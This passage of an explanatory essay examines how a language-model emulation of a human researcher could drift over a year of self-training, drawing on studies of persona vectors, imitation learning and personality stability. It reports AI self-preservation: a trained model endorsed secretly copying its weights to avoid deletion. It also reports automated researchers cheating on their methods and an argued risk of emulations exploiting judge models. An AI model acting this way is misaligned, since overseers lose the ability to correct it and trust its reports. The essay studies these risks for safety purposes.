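Nief and colleagues show that this kind of transmission is fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank is the number of independent directions it can use. Transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks, faded at low and high ones, and disappeared when the team trained all the weights. They found no transmission in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether LoRA explains those results too.

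The effect also depended on using the same system message in training and testing. One student was trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, under a system message that introduced the student as ChatGPT. When tested under that message, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 0.9% under a message that introduced it as Qwen, its real name. An emulation would normally train and work under the same instruction to act as R, as in the first test. Developers who tested it under a different instruction could miss a trait that appeared in all of its work.

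### When a finding changes the character

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model behave badly on many others, an effect called emergent misalignment that Nief and colleagues cite from Betley and colleagues (2025). Automated research could easily supply narrow examples of bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in about 2.4% of the methods that Anthropic's automated researchers produced. Selecting methods by score alone would tend to keep the ones that cheat and raise their share of the training data. Nobody has tested whether a few per cent of such examples would change how an emulation behaves on other tasks.

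A true finding might have a similar effect. Juggins (2026), in *Learning New Facts Can Change LLM Behaviour*, wrote 6,903 documents about an invented research group that had concluded in 2027 that certain advanced AI systems were moral persons. After three training passes through them, the model Qwen3-32B largely accepted the claim. On 50 questions about an AI that had stolen money from its user in protest at degrading work, the share of the model's answers that sided with the AI rose from almost none to 38%. Putting a summary of the claim in the context, without any training, raised the share even further.

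Juggins then used another model to question the trained one in seven scenarios, usually five times each. In an interview about the welfare of AI systems, the trained model called itself a moral person and, in one run, endorsed secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion. The invented report had covered 11 other systems but not this one. In five workplace scenarios, the model behaved much as it had before training. A fault in its tool use spoiled the remaining comparison.

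R's emulation would be especially prone to this kind of overreach because it is an AI system that studies AI systems. If it found evidence that models like its underlying model hide their goals, and then trained on that evidence, it might treat the finding as a description of itself. The experiment used thousands of documents that all supported one claim. A year of the emulation's papers, notes and summaries about a single result might come close to that.

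*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* reports that after a model was trained on false facts, its internal activity separated true statements from false ones less cleanly. If the emulation were trained on a mistaken finding, such as "approach A does not work", the harm might therefore extend beyond approach A.

### Predicting a shift before training

Developers can test for some of these risks before they update the weights. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) studied "priming", in which a model that has learned a new fact applies it where it doesn't belong. Using 1,320 varied texts, the Google DeepMind study found that the probability a model gave to a text's keyword before training predicted how much priming would follow. R's developers could check this probability for each new finding.

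Persona vectors offer a way to predict changes in character. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, and software can find it from a plain description of the trait. To screen a training example, developers compare the activations it produces with the model's usual ones:

projection difference = (*h*_example − *h*_model) · *v*,

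where *h* stands for the activations and *v* for the trait's vector scaled to length one. A large positive value is a warning that the example will push the model towards the trait. The method can catch examples that look harmless to a model that reads them for content.

This method can miss gradual drift if *h*_model comes from the current emulation. The difference then averages zero over all the pages the emulation wrote in a month, because the same model wrote them. Over the selected pages, it measures only the selector's preference for that month. If that preference shifts a trait by 0.05 each month and the alarm is set at 0.2, the alarm never sounds, although the trait shifts by 0.6 in a year. If *h*_model instead comes from the emulation as it was on the first day, the alarm sounds in the fifth month. A comparison with activations on R's own pages would also reveal errors present from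 the start.

During training, developers can also add the unwanted trait's vector to the model's activations, so that fitting the data shifts the weights less toward that trait. They remove the vector afterwards. This requires a list of traits to guard against, and R's sense of which anomalies deserve a second look may be harder to describe than a trait like overconfidence.

### Replay, distillation and smaller updates

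The experiments on model collapse suggest replaying R's record in every round of training. This is the only remedy here that adds genuine evidence about her each time. But her record doesn't cover experiments she never saw, so the emulation still has to infer how she would have responded to them. Repeating the same two million words may also teach it to recite her old papers.

Self-distillation could produce more training text from R's record. Developers would load R's most relevant papers into the context, have the emulation write with them in view, and then train the same model to write those pages without the papers. This would deliberately use the route by which the cat-loving teacher's trait passed from an instruction in the context into the weights. The model would also learn anything the emulation had misread in the papers.

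Fast-slow training reduces how much the weights have to change. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternate between two kinds of update. A prompt optimiser quickly rewrites the model's instructions in response to detailed feedback, and reinforcement learning changes the weights more slowly. The instructions come to hold much of what is specific to a task. In tests on mathematics, code and fact-checking, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters, the method reached the same accuracy as reinforcement learning alone in as little as a third of the training steps.

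The updated models also stayed closer to the base model they started from. Tiwari and colleagues measured this with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ. At equal reward, the divergence was up to 70% lower than with reinforcement learning alone. The updated models also remained better at learning new tasks. After training on mathematics, a model trained only with reinforcement learning scored near zero when it was then trained on a fact-checking task, while the fast-slow model learned the task about as well as a model with no earlier training.

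On the fact-checking task, updating the weights alone gave 11.6% accuracy, updating the instructions alone gave 10.6%, and updating both gave 21.2%. Distilling the improved instructions into the weights worked less well than training both together. These results suggest that the developers of R's emulation could keep many findings in text that people can read and correct.

However, an update that keeps the emulation close to the base model can move it away from R. Suppose each page either shows a habit or doesn't, and the habit appears on 80% of R's pages and 30% of the default assistant's. An emulation that shows it on 60% of pages has a divergence of 0.19 from the assistant and 0.10 from R. An update that lowers the rate to 50% reduces the divergence from the assistant to 0.09 but raises the divergence from R to 0.22. An alternative update that raises the rate to 70% increases the divergence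 from the assistant to 0.34 but reduces the divergence from R to 0.03. A rule based on small departures from the base model would favour the first update.

The effect of keeping the weights close to the base model depends on how developers built the emulation. If R's character comes entirely from papers in the context, staying close preserves the model's ability to imitate her from those papers. If it comes from fine-tuning on her record, the base model lacks that character. Developers could instead measure divergence from the emulation as first built, which would prevent large changes but also preserve its original errors. Tiwari and colleagues tested their method on tasks with correct answers or scoring rubrics, not on personas, so its effect on an imitated character is unknown.

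### Where the loop might settle

A broader worry is that no remedy of this kind can work for long. Human text keeps a language model's imitation of people close to real human thought. But a model works differently from a brain internally, so as its own text replaces human text, small errors could compound until the model settles into a stable way of thinking far from any person's.

The evidence supports part of this argument. Small errors do compound when generated data replace the original, and a bias that always points the same way would carry the emulation towards a particular end state. For a rough calculation, suppose that the emulation starts at R's rate of 80%, and that each round of training leaves it slightly too close to the assistant. If a share *x* of the training pages shows R's habit, the updated emulation shows it at the rate

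30% + 0.95 × (*x* − 30%).

The result depends heavily on what goes into each round.

| Training data in each monthly round | Rate after 1 year | Rate after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| The latest month's pages only | 57% | 30% |
| 90% latest pages, 10% R's record | 65% | 63% |
| Half latest pages, half R's record | 75% | 75% |
| R's record and every page written so far | 75% | 71% |

With no replay, a 5% bias eventually turns the emulation into the assistant in this respect. Keeping R's pages at a small, fixed share of the training data stops the decline well before that. Keeping all of R's and the emulation's pages slows the decline greatly but does not stop it, because R's share keeps shrinking. The 5% is an assumption, and developers could estimate the real figure for a given habit by running a few rounds and counting how often the habit appears.

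The assumption that the end state must be alien or degraded is a weaker part of the argument. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a theoretical study from 2026, describes how successive learners trained on one another's output can settle on a stable, well-structured set of data. The networks are far simpler than language models, and the paper's discussion calls for extensions before anyone applies the result more widely. If R's emulation behaved the same way, its thinking might become tidier than hers over the years, and a reviewer could easily mistake that for progress.

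## Whether an imitation can learn as the person would

In a year of work, R would come to understand things that aren't in her record, and a faithful emulation would have to learn them too. Researchers disagree about whether imitation can produce this learning.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that imitation can capture a snapshot of a person but not how that person learns over weeks and months. His main opponent has been Cole Wyeth, who studies the mathematical theory of agents and has proposed an alignment plan that depends on faithful imitation. They argued about the plan in 2025, and Byrnes set out his case at length in 2026.

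Byrnes gives the example of an ordinary person called Joe. A language model could imitate Joe as he is today. It could also imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, because many people who know the subject have written about it. Byrnes doubts that the model could reproduce Joe's learning in a way that would carry over to a field nobody has written about. He would expect a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people learning category theory to pick up the theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not the general skill of making sense of something new.

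He accepts that models learn from their context over short periods and might match what people can work out in a minute, but R's emulation would have to learn for months.

### Extending a chess player's improvement

Byrnes and Wyeth used AlphaZero, a program that learns chess and Go by playing against itself, as a test case for their disagreement. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, running a neural network thousands of times. After each game, it adjusts the network's weights based on who won. Byrnes estimates that this process repeats fifty million times.

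In his thought experiment, developers stop AlphaZero's training at a chess rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. They train a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on every stage of the improvement from 0 to 2500. Then they freeze the transformer's weights and let it continue the sequence. The question is whether it would reach 3500, as AlphaZero could with more self-play. In the Elo rating system, a player's expected score per game against an opponent rated *d* points higher is

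1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

which is about 0.003 for a gap of 1,000 points. A player rated 2500 would expect about three points from 1,000 games against one rated 3500, so the transformer would have to discover a great deal of chess that none of its examples contained.

Byrnes was confident that a transformer trained to imitate successive stages of AlphaZero would fail to improve beyond them. It could learn to play like each stage without learning the procedure that produced the next. To go further with its own weights frozen, it would have to reproduce in its activations the effect of millions of adjustments to another network with 30 million weights.

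Wyeth first called the claim that an imitation learner would succeed "certainly false". When he realised that Byrnes also meant future imitation learners, he changed his answer to yes, provided the imitator could use a game simulator and play about as many games as AlphaZero. It would not need AlphaZero's search procedure. He reasoned that because humans learn, a sufficiently good imitation of a human should also learn.

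Byrnes agrees with this for an ideal imitator, which would consider every possible computer program and give a program of *ℓ* bits an initial weight of about 2^(−*ℓ*). AlphaZero's training code is one of those programs, so the imitator would find it given enough data. But no real computer can run this search. Training a transformer finds only the closest match among the things a transformer can compute, and Byrnes thinks a full learning algorithm is far outside that set. Foster and colleagues' guarantees for imitation were similarly limited, since they required an imitator that could represent its expert exactly. Developers could search for the learning algorithm directly, but Byrnes notes that even fairly ambitious searches like this cover only about 100 bits of choices, roughly the information in a dozen characters of code.

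Gwern Branwen objected that Byrnes was overrating the difficulty of search, because a search is an algorithm and a language model can write out an algorithm's steps as text. A Go board has 361 points, so a model could record a position, with a value estimate for every point, in several hundred tokens. A context window of 200,000 tokens would hold about 200 positions. The model could take the 14 most promising moves and the 14 best replies to each, which makes 196 positions two moves ahead. It would evaluate these and use the results to rewrite the original position with better estimates. Training the model to predict the corrected version would improve its first guesses, and the cycle could repeat over many games.

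Byrnes replied that he didn't particularly disagree. The last step of Branwen's proposal changes the weights, and his point was that some system has to change them. The proposal suggests that a model may not need a separate search program, but the improvement comes from training on its own corrected estimates, which is no longer imitation of a teacher. The improvement also depends on the rules of Go to determine who has won, and R's emulation would have no comparable way to determine which of two research directions was better.

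Small experiments suggest that networks can imitate some learning rules. One participant in the 2026 discussion trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to imitate a rule called UCB (upper confidence bound) for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. In its standard form, UCB picks the machine with the highest value of

average payout so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

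where *t* is the total number of plays and *n* the number on that machine. The network was trained on runs of 50 plays and reportedly went on learning successfully up to play 100. This supports Wyeth in a simple case, because a frozen network carried a learning rule beyond the length of its examples. However, UCB has to remember only two numbers for each machine, while AlphaZero's learning changes 30 million weights.

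Another participant cited an agent trained to imitate a second agent's learning history. Byrnes asked whether the imitator had ever scored higher than anything in its training data. If it hadn't, it might have copied the second agent's final strategy without learning how to find one, like a student who watches R spend three months finding a bug and then finds the same bug in an afternoon. The participant pointed to a graph but later agreed that it didn't show what Byrnes had asked for.

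### A textbook in the context window

Byrnes also imagines removing linear algebra, and everything derived from it, from a language model's training text, then putting linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window. He predicts that the model could not extend the subject or answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks. Linear algebra is a large set of interdependent concepts, such as matrices, rank, determinants and eigenvectors, and a typical textbook sentence connects several of them. He thinks that adding the notes of the mathematicians who invented the subject would not help.

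His reason concerns *serial depth*, the number of steps a network can carry out in sequence. A transformer has a fixed stack of layers. For each token, layer 1 processes the token together with those before it, layer 2 processes the results from layer 1, and so on. A result from layer 7 can reach layer 8 at later tokens, but never layer 4. One trip through the stack, called a forward pass, produces the next token. A chain of reasoning within a single pass can have only as many steps as the model has layers, however long the textbook is.

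Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs ten of them to work out each new concept from the one before. A chain of ten concepts then uses all 100 layers and leaves none for applying the tenth. A student can spend a week on each concept, so matrices are familiar to her by the time she reaches eigenvectors. The model's weights have not changed, so it has to work out matrices again for each token it produces.

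The main reply to Byrnes is that models can reason in writing. Each time a model writes a token, the output of its last layer feeds back into its first. Over *T* tokens, a model with *L* layers can therefore take up to *T* × *L* sequential steps. For a 100-layer model, 1,000 tokens of reasoning raise the limit from 100 steps to 100,000. The participant who made this reply suggested that a model could work out what a matrix is, then write an explanation suited to how it reads. Its early layers could then recognise the idea quickly, and the stored activations for the explanation would serve the same purpose as updated weights.

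Byrnes answered that the model's written reasoning amounts to another textbook. The real textbooks already explain matrices carefully, and the model must read its own notes with the same frozen weights and the same number of layers. Each token also carries little information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, while a layer's activations for one token hold 160,000 bits if they consist of 10,000 16-bit numbers. A 500-token explanation could therefore return at most about 8,300 bits to the first layer. The richer activations from the upper layers remain available, but only to the layers above them.

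The reply shows that serial depth sets no absolute limit on a model that writes, but it leaves open whether a model can, in practice, put a new idea into words that its early layers can use. The participant conceded that current models are bad at this and would fail the linear algebra test, and later became slightly less confident that a good enough explanation could exist. Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had run the test.

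Part of the limit comes from the transformer's design, and another kind of network might avoid that part. If a network fed its last layer's activations directly back into its first, its depth would grow with every token. Byrnes granted that a network carrying a billion numbers forward this way could in principle imitate another system's billion weights as they changed. He doubted that anyone could train it to do so, or run it without an enormous increase in cost.

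How much this matters for R depends on how far her work would depart from existing ideas. Byrnes says that an eight-hour programming job need not involve any learning for someone who has already read two billion lines of code, because most such jobs recombine familiar pieces. His opponent thought that automating AI research might not require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, since statistics and machine learning already have well-developed concepts. A snapshot of R with good notes might do most of her year's research if she would have spent the year combining known methods. Building a new theory of how models come to deceive would be more like inventing linear algebra.

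### Models that lack part of what people know

Some experiments from 2026 come closer to the linear algebra test, although none reproduces it. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters, only on English text from before 1931 (Boing Boing, *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930*, 2026). *Introducing talkie* reports a test that compared models trained on such old text with models of the same design trained on the web. The models had to solve Python programming problems, with a few example functions in their context.

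In one problem, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. A successful answer repeated the encoder with a minus sign in place of a plus. This suggests some grasp of how one operation undoes another, but ciphers are much older than 1931, and the solution didn't require a chain of new concepts. The scoring was also generous, because a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. A model with a 1% chance on each attempt would solve it 63% of the time. Even so, the models trained on old text reportedly did much worse than their modern counterparts, though they improved with size.

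*Nothing from Something* (2026) tests how small GPT-2-type models learn a single missing concept, zero. Pretraining on ordinary language helped the models learn new mathematical concepts faster. They may have carried over the everyday idea of "nothing", but the experiment did not establish this. The result fits both positions, since Byrnes also expects models to do well with ideas related to what their weights already contain. It doesn't show what happens when dozens of connected concepts are missing.

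*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained only on synthetic sequences that shared some statistical properties with text but none of its content or grammar. The model then had to infer the structure of real language from its context alone. This is evidence against the broad claim that a model with frozen weights can't learn an unfamiliar domain, and some support for Wyeth's idea of training a network to learn. But finding patterns in text is much easier than extending a mathematical theory, so Byrnes's prediction about linear algebra remains untested.

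*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that current models are weak at cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next one easier. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and it may also improve her understanding of the earlier ones. Larger models are better at keeping old skills while learning new ones, but they don't reliably build on the old ones in this way. The essay suggests that a combination of notes, retrieval and distillation into the weights may be enough. It also considers a more basic change, because language models separate learning in context from learning in the weights more sharply than brains do. Even without such a change, language models have recently appeared to achieve new insights, so R's emulation might make discoveries without learning as R does.

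### How added learning weakens the safety argument

By 2026 Wyeth agreed that learning in context, without weight updates, would probably not be enough. He said this view had made his forecasts of AI progress worse, and he now leaned towards betting on small modifications, such as occasional fine-tuning on a model's own reasoning. Byrnes agreed that training a model on its own output would count as real continual learning, but doubted it could give the model useful new concepts.

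If the developers of R's emulation freeze its weights, it may never understand what R would have understood after a year of work. If they add an algorithm that updates the weights, it may learn much more, but some of its changes will come from that algorithm and not from R. Cohen and Hutter's safety argument doesn't cover those changes.

Byrnes illustrates the problem with Pac-Man. Suppose developers train an agent to imitate players who are kind to the ghosts, then let it improve through reinforcement learning with the score as its reward. In the first maze of the original arcade game, eating ghosts can earn up to 12,000 points, while all the dots and power pellets together earn 2,600. The agent would soon stop being kind. R's habit of abandoning a promising result when a control looks weak would be just as vulnerable if developers rewarded her emulation for finished papers.

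Wyeth replied that developers would train the system only to imitate, with no second objective. They would use better algorithms that stayed faithful for longer, and learning as a human learns would be part of the imitation. He later described two levels of learning. An outer process would adjust the system to match the teacher's output, starting from strong built-in assumptions about how such a teacher learns. While the system ran, an inner process would update its weights, or a rich enough set of activations, in a way learned through the outer process. Byrnes restated this as a search through a family of learning algorithms for the one that behaves like Joe, and agreed that it could work in principle. Wyeth acknowledged that developers would need an excellent continual learning algorithm before they could begin.

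This plan would preserve part of the safety argument. But the outer process could compare the emulation's learning with R's only where her record shows her learning. If her notebooks document 30 changes of mind, developers have 30 cases for checking the inner process. They would be extrapolating when the emulation entered a field R had never studied.

The emulation's existing values could also guide an added learning algorithm. In a separate discussion with Byrnes, one participant argued that people similarly interpret new experiences in light of what they already care about, which often strengthens those values. People also set themselves subgoals, and they often notice when success at one has taken them away from what they wanted. An AI could likewise check its updates against its existing character, and developers could continue character training throughout. The participant added that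 some learning involves no reward, as when a surprising observation changes a belief.

Byrnes answered that learning to predict the world corrects beliefs but does not determine what to do with them. A failed prediction can teach R's emulation that a method is unreliable, but not whether to publish a result that depends on it. He also doubted that character training would keep working. In human writing, a promise to be honest usually comes before honest text, so training a model to make that promise also makes it more honest. If such promises on the internet had always come before lies, the same training would teach it to lie. As learning moves the weights further from their original state, developers can rely less on such links between what a model promises and how it behaves.

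Developers could instead have a separate model with fixed weights judge the emulation's behaviour. Byrnes expects that strong training against a fixed judge would teach the emulation to exploit the judge's mistakes, while weak training would eventually fail to correct an emulation that had drifted too far.

These objections are strongest for unlimited learning. Byrnes has in mind something like the whole growth of human knowledge since 30,000 BC, a far larger change than a year of R's research. The objections still give developers a reason to prefer updates that teach the emulation what its experiments found over updates that reward it for success. Juggins's experiment with an invented research group suggests that learning new facts can also change a model's conduct, but training on facts does not directly reward the emulation for giving up R's standards.

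### Many short runs

Byrnes asked why developers, if they could make a faithful imitation of Joe, shouldn't run a million copies at 100 times human speed and have them work on AI safety. Wyeth replied that it might be hard to imitate a person faithfully for 1,000 years. It isn't clear what the right behaviour would be, because no human has lived that long. At 100 times human speed, a copy would go through 1,000 years in ten. A copy of R would get through the remaining 30 years of her career in less than four months.

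Developers could avoid such long runs by using many short ones, each restarted from R's record. If they save no notes and leave the weights unchanged, one run's conclusions cannot affect the next. Every run still begins with the same imperfect likeness of R, but errors have less time to build up. In Ross and Bagnell's worst case, dividing the same work among *m* equal runs divides the expected loss by *m*. With a 0.0001 chance of a slip on each page, a single run of 1,000 pages loses about 50 pages, while 20 runs of 50 pages lose about 2.5 pages in total.

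Wyeth thinks that short simulations working on many problems in parallel would be powerful, but probably much less capable than easier options. A laboratory that relied on them might fall behind competitors whose systems were not limited to short simulations.

Byrnes doubts that short runs could make deep progress, even with notes. He imagines capable adults from a century before linear algebra who work one after another, for an hour each, and pass notes along. He thinks they would never invent the subject, because nobody could absorb so many unfamiliar ideas in an hour, however good the notes were. He was answering someone who thought people who forgot everything after an hour might still invent almost anything if they took notes obsessively and kept improving how they took them.

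Passing notes between runs also lets one run's mistakes influence the next, which restarting was supposed to prevent. The notes take up space as well. Suppose R's own pages fill half of her emulation's 500,000-word context window, leaving room for 12.5 days of writing at 20,000 words a day. If each run leaves a 10,000-word note for all later runs, every new run has half a day less than the one before. After 25 runs, which together provide about 160 days of work, the notes fill the available space. Notes half as long would allow about 320 days, but each would preserve less of what its run had learned.

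Short runs suit some research tasks much better than others. Restarted copies of R could check proofs or review papers by the thousand with little opportunity to drift. They would be much less suited to a problem that would take R herself three years to understand, unless developers let the emulation's history accumulate.

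## How much the real person would have changed

If R's emulation has different opinions after a year of work, it hasn't necessarily become less like her, because R would have changed in that year too. To judge its drift, developers need some idea of how much a real person's answers, traits and research judgement change over the same period.

### How consistently people answer the same questions

People often answer a question differently the second time even if nothing has changed their minds. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 people 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, then asked them again two weeks later. On average, participants gave the same answer 81.25% of the time.

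Hout and Hastings (2016), in *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey*, looked at longer periods, using panels of people who answered the survey three times between 2006 and 2014. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, 62 of the 293 questions scored above 0.85, 71 scored between 0.70 and 0.85, and 160 scored lower. Factual questions, especially those about demography and religion, were generally more reliable than subjective ones. Most of the 15 questions that scored below 0.40 concerned discrimination and racial stereotypes.

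A low reliability score can reflect real change in people's lives rather than careless answers. Questions about unemployment and hours worked were less reliable than most other questions about work because a recession had changed people's lives between interviews. R's opinion of a method could look equally unreliable in a year when strong evidence against the method emerged.

It also matters whether changes last. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey used 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the same panels to compare two explanations of individual change. One is that people actively update their beliefs when they meet new information, and the other is that their dispositions settle early in life and stay stable. A third interview can help tell these apart. Suppose someone supports a policy in 2006 and opposes it in 2008. If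 she has updated her view, her 2008 answer is the better guide to what she will say in 2010, but if her answers only vary around a settled view, her 2006 answer is just as good a guide. The results were complex, but they fitted the settled dispositions explanation better.

So an emulation that kept R's general social attitudes unchanged for a year might be a fair likeness of her. This is less plausible for her views on her own subject, because much of her work consists of looking for reasons to change them.

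### How personality changes over the years

*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running studies of 166,971 people in four countries to estimate how the average levels of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) change with age. The averages moved by only 0.017 to 0.026 standard deviations from one year to the next, depending on the trait. Between ages 15 and 90, extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations and conscientiousness rose by 0.48.

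These averages show little about how much R herself would change. If half of a group became more extraverted and the other half became less so by the same amount, the average would stay the same even though everyone had changed.

The correlation between people's scores at two different times is more informative about individuals. In *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?*, the average correlation across the five traits was 0.675 between Years 1 and 3, 0.692 between Years 3 and 6, and 0.564 between Years 1 and 6. Measurement error lowers all three figures, but together they allow a rough estimate of its size. If the error is equally large each time, and a trait's future depends only on its present level, then

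reliability ≈ (0.675 × 0.692) / 0.564 ≈ 0.83.

Dividing 0.564 by 0.83 gives about 0.68 for the correlation between the students' underlying traits in Years 1 and 6. This is only approximate, because the three correlations come from slightly different groups of students. It still suggests that much of the change was real.

Training also changed the students' average trait levels. Their agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations in six years, whereas the average yearly rate Wright and colleagues found would give about 0.12. Young adults may change faster than other people, but the difference suggests that a population average could be a poor baseline for someone in a demanding period of work.

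Little of someone's personality may stay the same over a lifetime. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* compared teachers' ratings of children with ratings of the same people 63 years later, and estimated stabilities between −0.16 and 0.26 for six characteristics. Some of the apparent change may be due to the different raters. Even so, a proposal to simulate a researcher for many decades would have to allow for very large ordinary human change.

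### A baseline for research judgement

None of these figures measures research judgement, such as how large an experiment would have to be before R believed its result. Her publication list would show when she changed topic, but she might change topic because a grant had ended and still judge evidence as before. She could also reverse her opinion of a theory without changing topic.

Developers could get a rough baseline from the real researcher's record. Suppose her notebooks cover 20 years, and she abandoned her main line of research in three of them, or 15%. If 12 of 20 copies of her emulation abandon it in their first year, they are probably changing too easily, even if each copy gives sensible reasons. This check would catch only large differences, because three changes in 20 years are compatible with a yearly chance between about 3% and 38%.

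### Dividing accuracy by a person's own consistency

Park and colleagues used their two-week retest to judge simulations of the people they had surveyed. They gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each person, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to imitate that person. They then calculated

normalised accuracy = share of the person's answers that the simulation matched / share that the person repeated two weeks later.

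The simulations matched 68.85% of the answers, so their normalised accuracy was 68.85 / 81.25, or about 0.85. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses, the 0.85 is not a raw agreement rate, and the test did not follow anyone over a longer period.

A simulation can earn much of this score with little or no information about the individual. The questions had 3.7 possible answers on average, so random guessing would match 27% of the person's answers. Subtracting that from both figures lowers the ratio from 0.85 to 0.77. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalised accuracy of 0.71.

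Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose R gives her usual answer to any yes-or-no question 90% of the time. Two sets of her answers will agree on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). A simulation that always gives her usual answer is more consistent than she is and will agree with her on 90%, for a normalised accuracy of 1.10 (0.90 / 0.82).

The main problem with applying the two-week retest to a year's work is that the interval is too short. Park and colleagues point out that few attitudes should change in two weeks. For 108 of the 131 questions they could compare, people were more consistent over that time than expected from Hout and Hastings's reliability figures. The retest therefore mostly measures how much people's answers vary when their views stay the same.

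Suppose R answers 100 yes-or-no questions about research and gives the same answers to 80 of them two weeks later. Her emulation matches 68 of her original answers, so it scores 68/80, or 0.85. After a year of work, R gives her original answer to only 65 of the questions. If the emulation has not changed, it still matches 68 of her original answers and still scores 0.85. Dividing by her one-year consistency instead would give 68/65, or 1.05, and the emulation would seem to have improved because R had changed. Neither score measures how well the emulation matches R's current answers.

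Developers would have to compare the emulation with R's new answers. The table assumes that the emulation began with all 100 of her original answers and that she changed 35 of them during the year.

| What the emulation does during the year | Answers it shares with R at the end |
|---|---|
| Changes none of its answers | 65 |
| Changes 35 answers at random | 54.5 on average |
| Changes 35 answers, including 25 that R changed | 80 |

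The emulation could therefore change as much as R did and still match her less well than if it had not changed at all. It does better than that only if R also made at least 18 of its 35 changes.

A later version of the study by Park and colleagues, which used Claude Opus 5.5, suggests that choices are harder to simulate than opinions. In five economic games played for real money, the simulations predicted people's choices about as well as assuming everyone would make the average choice. This is a concern for an emulated researcher, whose judgement shows mainly in what it chooses to do.

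The same version also reports a result related to reversion. Simulations given only demographic details matched the real person's answers 61% of the time, but matched those of a simulation with no personal information 75% of the time. Simulations given interviews and survey answers matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64%. A detailed record can therefore make a simulation more like the person than like the model's default, at least before it has done any work.

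### Tests of simulated people over time

Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, tested whether models change from day to day as people do. They created 300 fictional employees with traits drawn from published population figures, and had one model write a portrait of each employee and an account of six working days. They then had 36 models play the employees, and 34 produced complete results. After each day's account, the model rated the employee's engagement with work, creativity, trust in the team, and sense of safety in taking risks in front of the team.

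The models mostly got the direction of relationships right. Links between traits and ratings, such as more conscientious employees being more engaged, had the expected direction in 84.3% of cases on average. Links between a day's circumstances and that day's ratings had it in 72.6% of cases.

However, the links between daily circumstances and ratings were very weak. Vaid and Whillans compared each day's rating with the same employee's average and found correlations of about 0.05, while published studies of people report 0.20 to 0.70. A circumstance therefore accounts for about 0.25% of daily variation in the models, compared with 4% to 49% in people (the squares of the correlations). The distribution of ratings was also usually wrong, and larger models were not consistently more realistic. An emulation of R with the same weakness might become less confident after a failed replication, as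 R would, but by far too little.

It isn't clear that the models caused the weak links. They were all given the same accounts, which may have reflected the day's circumstances only faintly. The choice of ratings also contributed, because the four qualities vary more between people than from day to day. When Vaid and Whillans tested exhaustion, fatigue and flow, which vary more from day to day, the correlations rose from about 0.02 to between 0.06 and 0.08, still well below the human range. The models also reacted to days that another model had written, so the benchmark can't show what happens when a simulated person faces the consequences of its own decisions.

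Telling a model how much time has passed may not help much. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, simulated people who had answered surveys at several points in the COVID-19 pandemic. They varied whether the prompt gave a date, information about the pandemic or recent events, and made some of these details deliberately wrong. The models usually recognised the dates and events, but this hardly affected how well they predicted people's answers. Gemma-4-31B-it's accuracy stayed between 78.4% and 78.8%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash's between 76.5% and 77.0%. However, gpt-oss-120b became less accurate when the prompt gave a past date or invented events.

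A date can improve predictions only if people's answers changed over time, so some of this stability may reflect stable attitudes. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that telling R's emulation in its instructions that a year had passed would make it answer as R would a year later.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a much longer record of one real person, a volunteer who donated ten years of private messages, 72,652 in all. The team used the messages to simulate the volunteer by fine-tuning a model, retrieving old messages, using a memory system, and combining fine-tuning with either retrieval or the memory system. Judges received a question with the volunteer's real answer and several simulated ones, and ranked the answers by how likely each seemed to be real.

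Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real answer first more often than any simulated one. Five strangers who had seen only a basic profile did not, and they significantly preferred one method's answers to the real ones. Reviewers who know R only from her published biography would therefore be poor judges of her emulation. Fine-tuning was better at reproducing the volunteer's style, while retrieval and memory were better at reproducing the volunteer's opinions.

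Guo and colleagues also varied how many years of messages the simulation could use, starting with the most recent. Its wording matched the volunteer's more closely as the messages went back to about eight years, then the similarity levelled off and declined slightly. They suggest that the oldest messages may have been out of date. This is weak evidence because the study used one volunteer, a small model and scores based on overlapping words, but it points to a problem with building an emulation from an entire career. R's record contains her opinions at 30 as well as at 50, so an emulation that moved towards the younger R would have drifted even though the opinions it expressed were in her record.

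### Comparing the emulation with her later work

In the most direct test for R, developers would build the emulation only from material written before a cut-off, such as the end of 2024. They would let it work for a year, then compare its work with what R wrote in 2025. Her decisions would matter more than her wording: which hypotheses she gave up, which papers she recommended for publication, and which results she thought somebody should replicate.

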